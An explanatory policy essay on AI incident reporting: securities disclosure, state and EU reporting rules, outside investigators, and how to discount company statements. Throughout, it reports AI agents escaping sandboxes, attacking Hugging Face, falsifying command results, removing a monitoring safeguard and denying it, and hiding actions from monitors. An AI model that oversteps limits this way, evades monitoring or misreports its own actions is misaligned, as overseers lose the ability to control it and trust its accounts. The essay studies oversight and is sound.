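Publicly traded companies in the United States must also describe their most significant risks in an annual report to the SEC. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of these reports, notes that false or incomplete statements can lead to penalties, lawsuits or criminal charges. Investors also expect prompt news of some events, including serious cyberattacks. OpenAI was still privately held when its agents filled the wiki, so it did not have to file an annual report with the SEC.

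Suppose researchers collected 300 AI incidents at listed companies and found that the companies' securities filings specifically described only three of them.

That could happen without any concealment, because the law requires companies to report only what is material, which roughly means what a reasonable investor would probably care about. In one of the incidents, for example, a chatbot might have given a customer harmful advice, and the company might have paid him $1 million. If the company makes $50 billion a year in profit, the payment is 0.002% of that, and few investors would sell their shares over it, however badly the advice hurt the customer. If only one in 100 of the incidents was material, lawyers who applied the rule honestly would produce the same total of three.

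Materiality might not explain the whole gap. Many small failures can together reveal a weakness that investors would want to know about, even if no single failure does. Companies can also warn in general terms that their AI products could cause harm. When such harm has already happened, the warning resembles hedging, but it need not come from a manager protecting his position, because lawyers write this way about most risks, partly to avoid lawsuits.

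To distinguish between the explanations, the researchers would have to ask independent experts which of the 300 incidents were material, without telling them what the companies had filed. If the experts picked roughly the same three, the filings would be doing what the law requires, but if they picked 40, that would suggest the companies had left out material incidents. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons for AI incidents from the reporting of cyberattacks. Even a well-designed disclosure rule would serve investors first. The moderator of DseWiki had no stake in the decision, and he could not have learned from a securities filing whose agents were filling his website.

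## Correcting for distortion in AI developers' incident reports

Securities law protects investors, but three American states have passed laws specifically about AI incidents. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the three laws define the term identically. The duty to report prohibits a company from keeping an incident to itself or waiting for a convenient moment to disclose it, but only if the incident meets that definition.

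### What the rules require

The state definition covers four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

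The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, has its own list of serious incidents. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach |
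| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Usual recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Published in July 2025 |

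KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stresses that telling California's emergency office about an incident is not the same as telling the public. According to Arnold and Llerena, the state laws require little more in a report than the date and a brief summary, so a company could comply with a few vague sentences.

### The Hugging Face attack and the fourth trigger

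The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so in California only the fourth kind of incident could apply. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. KQED states that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion as covering only tests designed to provoke deception, and the law's wording supports them. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena doubted most that the attack showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, since it caused limited financial damage and was far from causing mass casualties.

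The investigators' report in August strengthened the case that the agents had been deceptive, because it showed them falsifying the results of commands and trying to fool a scorer. But OpenAI had identified its agents as the attackers on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have passed on 4 August, while the investigators were still revising their drafts. A company could honestly conclude within the deadline that the law did not apply, and learn later that it might. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a report only if the company already has information that the report should produce.

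The agents on the German wiki fall further outside the definition, because evading limits on their internet access and wasting a moderator's time is hard to describe as a catastrophic risk. One of the October incidents comes closer. Business Today reports that GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring safeguard during a coding task and then denied having done so. The incident involved both the developer's monitoring and a false statement to the developer, and OpenAI classified it as highly critical. It would meet the definition only if it were also shown to have materially increased catastrophic risk.

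OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company's staff analyse each incident to determine whether any law requires a report. If they decide that none does, the state may never learn that there was a decision to make. A rule could require companies to record such decisions with their reasons and let the regulator inspect a sample.

European rules seem to fit the Hugging Face attack better, because a cyberattack can count as a serious incident without killing anyone. A five-day deadline starting on 20 July would have ended on the 25th. OpenAI had already gone public by then, but the code also expects a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. There is a gap here too, because OpenAI applies the risk processes in its framework to models it has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, and an unreleased model carried out most of the attack.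 KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

California's law also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But an employee worried about the wiki would have struggled to show either a breach or a catastrophic risk, and the law does not protect employees who talk to an outside research group.

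California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In his quoted remarks, he objects to a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, but does not accuse OpenAI of failing to file a report. The suit is therefore little evidence of how strictly California enforces the reporting duty.

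### Outside investigators and their terms

A company that reports every incident on time is still describing its own conduct. On 28 July METR proposed that developers log incidents in which agents defy their instructions, and that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would look for root causes, such as a training run that rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned remedy would stop it.

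According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally they would also remove parts of the training data, retrain a model and see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR concedes that this could take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry.

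No company has yet agreed to all of this for an incident, but several arrangements now give outsiders some access.

| Arrangement | Scope | What the company may remove | What investigators may say about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face inquiry, July–August 2026 | Seven agreed questions and dates set by OpenAI | Nearly anything not already public | Whether OpenAI removed anything important without the text saying so |
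| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, 21 July–11 August | One monitoring system | Sensitive information | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Listed categories only | What kind of material Anthropic removed, and whether METR agrees |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Four claims about whether models work against their developers | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How the removals affect the conclusions |

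METR's agreement with Anthropic gives investigators the most freedom. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is so far the only organisation with this status. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's permission to publish.

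The monitoring test at OpenAI shows how much a public summary can leave out. One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research found ways for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the public got a broad summary, and the two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had cut. METR did say that OpenAI had redacted some findings, the Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold technical details that could help an attacker. But the researchers had not verified OpenAI's claim that it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards.

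### OpenAI's November agreements

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research team and chooses which employees the team may interview. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article's main criticisms rest on published terms.

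Zvi Mowshowitz quotes those terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and may set its own priorities within that run, a scope OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The largest gap in the Hugging Face inquiry was that it did not check this either.

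Under an unusual rule in its terms, Apollo may publish what employees tell it in interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer says he warned his manager about a flaw in June. OpenAI might refuse to confirm this because he is mistaken or because he is right, and readers would learn only that it had refused. A message from June would settle the question, but nobody on these teams can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, whose group found the agents on the German wiki.

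Von Arx told NPR that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Someone with unwelcome news is unlikely to come forward on those terms. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that such arrangements have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen them.

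### Investigators who need another invitation

In all of these arrangements, the company chose which organisations to invite. Payment matters less than it did for the auditors in Gujarat, at least for METR. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR takes no compensation for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. METR could therefore afford to lose a company's goodwill, but it would still need the company's permission to study an unreleased model.

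In a statement on an earlier evaluation, METR said that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. OpenAI had not used its review to change METR's conclusions or tone, but METR still warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Companies do sometimes refuse evaluators access to their models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents in one set of trials, 17 of them involving an Anthropic model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic later withheld a new model from the institute's tests before release. Nothing published shows that the findings led to this decision. Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations to tighten its security, and that may be why it withheld the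 model. But other evaluators might still worry that publishing bad results could lose them access.

Anthropic compares its agreement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. But a bank cannot remove its inspectors, while no law requires Anthropic to keep METR. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony and the money to hire specialists such as METR. It could assign investigators and pay them from a common fund, as the Gujarat reform did. It would also need enough expertise of its own to know what to demand, and it could eventually become too close to the industry, as the firms that ran China's pollution monitors did with the cities.

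### Timelines, dissent and deletions

Rules about content can help even when the company writes the report itself. The most useful rule would require a timeline of who knew what, and when. It would give the dates when the behaviour began, when an employee first noticed it, when managers and senior leaders heard about it, and when the company told victims, regulators and the public. Job titles would be enough to identify people, so the company would not have to name junior staff.

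A timeline shows delays and leaves less room for hedging. OpenAI would have to replace its statement that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" with a list of those signals and their dates. Arnold and Llerena suggest similar questions, including how long the company took to detect the incident and whether it had seen a similar one before. Senator Richard Blumenthal has already raised the last question in a letter to OpenAI (Blumenthal, 2026). He quotes an employee who told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while" and asks for a list of them all.

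Companies could still choose a flattering starting point, for example by saying that an employee first knew of the problem when managers met to discuss the alert. Investigators can check such claims against the timestamps on the alerts and messages.

Recording dissent is meant to keep findings from being weakened as drafts move up a hierarchy. If someone who responded to the incident disagreed with an important conclusion, the report would include a short statement of the disagreement in that person's own words. OpenAI's disclosure framework lets an overruled employee appeal to senior leaders, but readers do not learn that anyone objected. In a team of five, though, colleagues would easily work out who wrote an unsigned dissent, and after the autumn dismissals some employees might not risk writing one. An outside investigator could collect objections privately and publish them together, but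 Apollo's rule on interviews would let OpenAI block any objection that Apollo could not confirm.

A log of redactions addresses undisclosed omissions. It also answers much of the objection about trade secrets, because it need not reveal any. An entry might read "two paragraphs on model design, removed by the company, no effect on the third conclusion". METR already does part of this with statements like the one at the front of the Hugging Face report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a similar statement covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

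An outsider can also judge whether the redactions were reasonable. In 2025, METR compared the public version of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks with what it had seen privately, and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. But such a check covers only omissions that are marked. A later Anthropic report relied heavily on unpublished internal evidence but had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, and METR did not review whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate. A log should therefore also list the main unpublished evidence behind a report.

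### An agent's account of its own conduct

A pilot reporting his own mistake may distort the story, and an AI agent can also give a false account of its actions. Companies increasingly rely on agents to explain their own actions and summarise those of other agents. Agents from several developers have invented results, hidden errors or denied actions they had taken. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and The Decoder reports that some involved made-up results or attempts to hide what the agents had done.

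An agent's account of its own actions can be wrong without any intention to deceive. The agent may have lost the relevant part of its record, or may give a plausible answer without checking. Either way, the remedy is to compare the account with other records. When Astra denied removing a monitor, anyone with a history of changes to the code could check the denial against it.

That history has to be kept where the agent cannot alter it. A company can have separate machines record each command, file change and network connection as it happens, and deny agents permission to edit or delete those records. Investigators could then compare the agent's explanation, its transcript and the separate records. The transcript alone is not enough, because agents can falsify results in it, as they did in the Hugging Face case. In October METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents'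 behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

Developers also need to keep records intact from the moment they suspect an incident. The first records the Hugging Face investigators received were too incomplete to trace most of the messages they sampled. A rule could require companies to preserve complete transcripts, outside records and the models involved until any inquiry ends. Storage is expensive and some records contain customers' data, so the duty should cover only the systems in the incident and expire on a fixed date.

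People have to read some of these records themselves. Mother Jones quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, as writing that the AI agents they used for analysis often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident. If an investigator checks a random sample of the summaries against the raw records, readers will at least learn how often the summaries were wrong.

### Triggers fixed in advance and floods of minor reports

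A company that decides after each incident whether to publish can always find a reason to wait. It has less choice if it commits beforehand to publish whenever certain observable events occur, such as an agent reaching an outside system without permission, disabling a monitor, or using another person's login. Employees can establish these facts within hours, without deciding whether the agent "deceived" anyone or what the event implies about the risk of catastrophe.

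Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on how much the government or the public would learn from an incident. They suggest that companies report unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. These criteria would easily have covered the Hugging Face attack. But "unexpected" again leaves the company to judge, and a developer that had seen many escapes could honestly call the next one expected. The observable facts could trigger the reporting deadline, and the broader test could determine how much detail the company must provide.

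One objection is that trivial reports would overwhelm regulators, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Arnold and Llerena propose periodic reports for most events and urgent notice only for the most severe. Companies could group similar minor cases, report how many there were, and describe one typical case in full.

Grouping minor incidents gives a company a new way to hide a serious one, by calling it minor. Random checks would limit this. Suppose a company logs 20,000 minor incidents a year and a regulator reads the full records of 200 chosen at random. If 2% of the incidents were actually serious, the regulator would have a 98% chance of finding at least one. If only 20 of the 20,000 were serious, the chance would be 18%. Sampling can expose frequent mislabelling but will usually miss a single mislabelled case, so protected channels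 for staff would still matter.

A strict reporting trigger can also discourage a company from looking for problems. A company that must report every disabled monitor can file fewer reports by checking its monitors less often. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in rules that apply only when a company performs a risk assessment, and they recommend minimum requirements for the assessments. As with hospital errors, a regulator should not treat a higher number of reports as proof that a company is more dangerous.

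### Reports as evidence in court

Lawyers have reason to fear a candid timeline, because a sentence such as "the on-call engineer saw the message board on 27 June and took no action" could help anyone who sues. If every admission becomes evidence, authors will write less, use vaguer words or let lawyers cut most of the content. Companies that volunteer information also attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. When KQED wrote about the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed escapes from test environments, and nobody could tell whether the others had had any.

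A duty that applies to every developer removes part of that disadvantage. Lawmakers could also limit how incident reports are used in court. American law generally keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, though the parties can still use the underlying evidence. A similar rule for AI incidents would let authors explain what went wrong without having their report used against the developer in such lawsuits, while victims could still obtain logs and question witnesses.

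Full immunity would be harder to justify. A pilot who reports to NASA is protected from a penalty for an inadvertent mistake, but a developer may have deliberately switched off a safeguard or accepted a risk, and someone outside the company may have been harmed as a result. Protection could instead depend on reporting on time and preserving the records, and a company that concealed the incident or destroyed evidence would lose it.

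### How far to believe "we found no evidence of wider harm"

Until such rules exist, readers have to correct for distortion themselves. Suppose that agents have escaped from a test, and the developer writes "we found no evidence of wider harm" in its report to a regulator who is already 80% sure that there was none. This sentence corresponds to a report that agreed with the president in the earlier model of Soviet estimates. Such a report had a likelihood ratio of 7 if all authors were honest and 3.25 if fallible ones pandered.

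Other readers may start with different beliefs. The table multiplies each reader's starting odds by the two ratios.

| Reader's belief in no wider harm before the report | Afterwards, if authors are honest (7) | Afterwards, if fallible authors pander (3.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 76% |
| 80% | 97% | 93% |
| 98% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

For the reader who starts at 80%, pandering raises the remaining chance of wider harm from about 3.5% to 7%, so the sentence is still reassuring, but less than it seems.

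All the model's inputs are guesses, because nobody has measured how many people who write AI incident reports are perfectly informed (the model assumes half), how often the others are right (75%) or how sure regulators are beforehand (80%). The ratio of 3.25 assumes that nobody will ever verify the report. That is too pessimistic for the Hugging Face attack, because the victim had its own records, but may be close to the truth for an incident that only the developer's staff can see. The model also leaves out that a developer might benefit from reassuring a regulator who expects the worst.

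The words "found no evidence" are also true if hardly anyone looked. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that there was no wider harm, and the investigation had a 90% chance of finding any that existed. An honest report of no evidence should raise that confidence to 98%. If the company would withhold one in five findings of harm, the same report should raise it only to 93%. If the investigation had just a 30% chance of finding the harm, the figures would be 85% and 84%. The author's honesty makes almost no difference after a weak search, so the reader should ask which systems the investigators examined, for what period and with which records.

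OpenAI made a similar statement about the October incidents, saying it had not identified any affected outside parties, according to Business Today. Since the incidents concerned OpenAI's own monitoring, a reader could reasonably have been near 98% confident that no outside party was affected before seeing the statement. Discounting the statement by any plausible amount would leave that confidence almost unchanged.

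Admissions deserve extra weight, because in the model pandering makes an unwelcome report stronger evidence. After its first account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI added that its agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms. A company has little reason to invent such a fact, so readers could readily believe it. They could also infer that the first account was incomplete.

The same questions apply to the investigators. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. "We believe no sensitive information was accessed in either incident," it wrote. METR holds AI companies' secrets and depends on their trust, so it too benefits if readers accept that statement without asking how thoroughly it searched.
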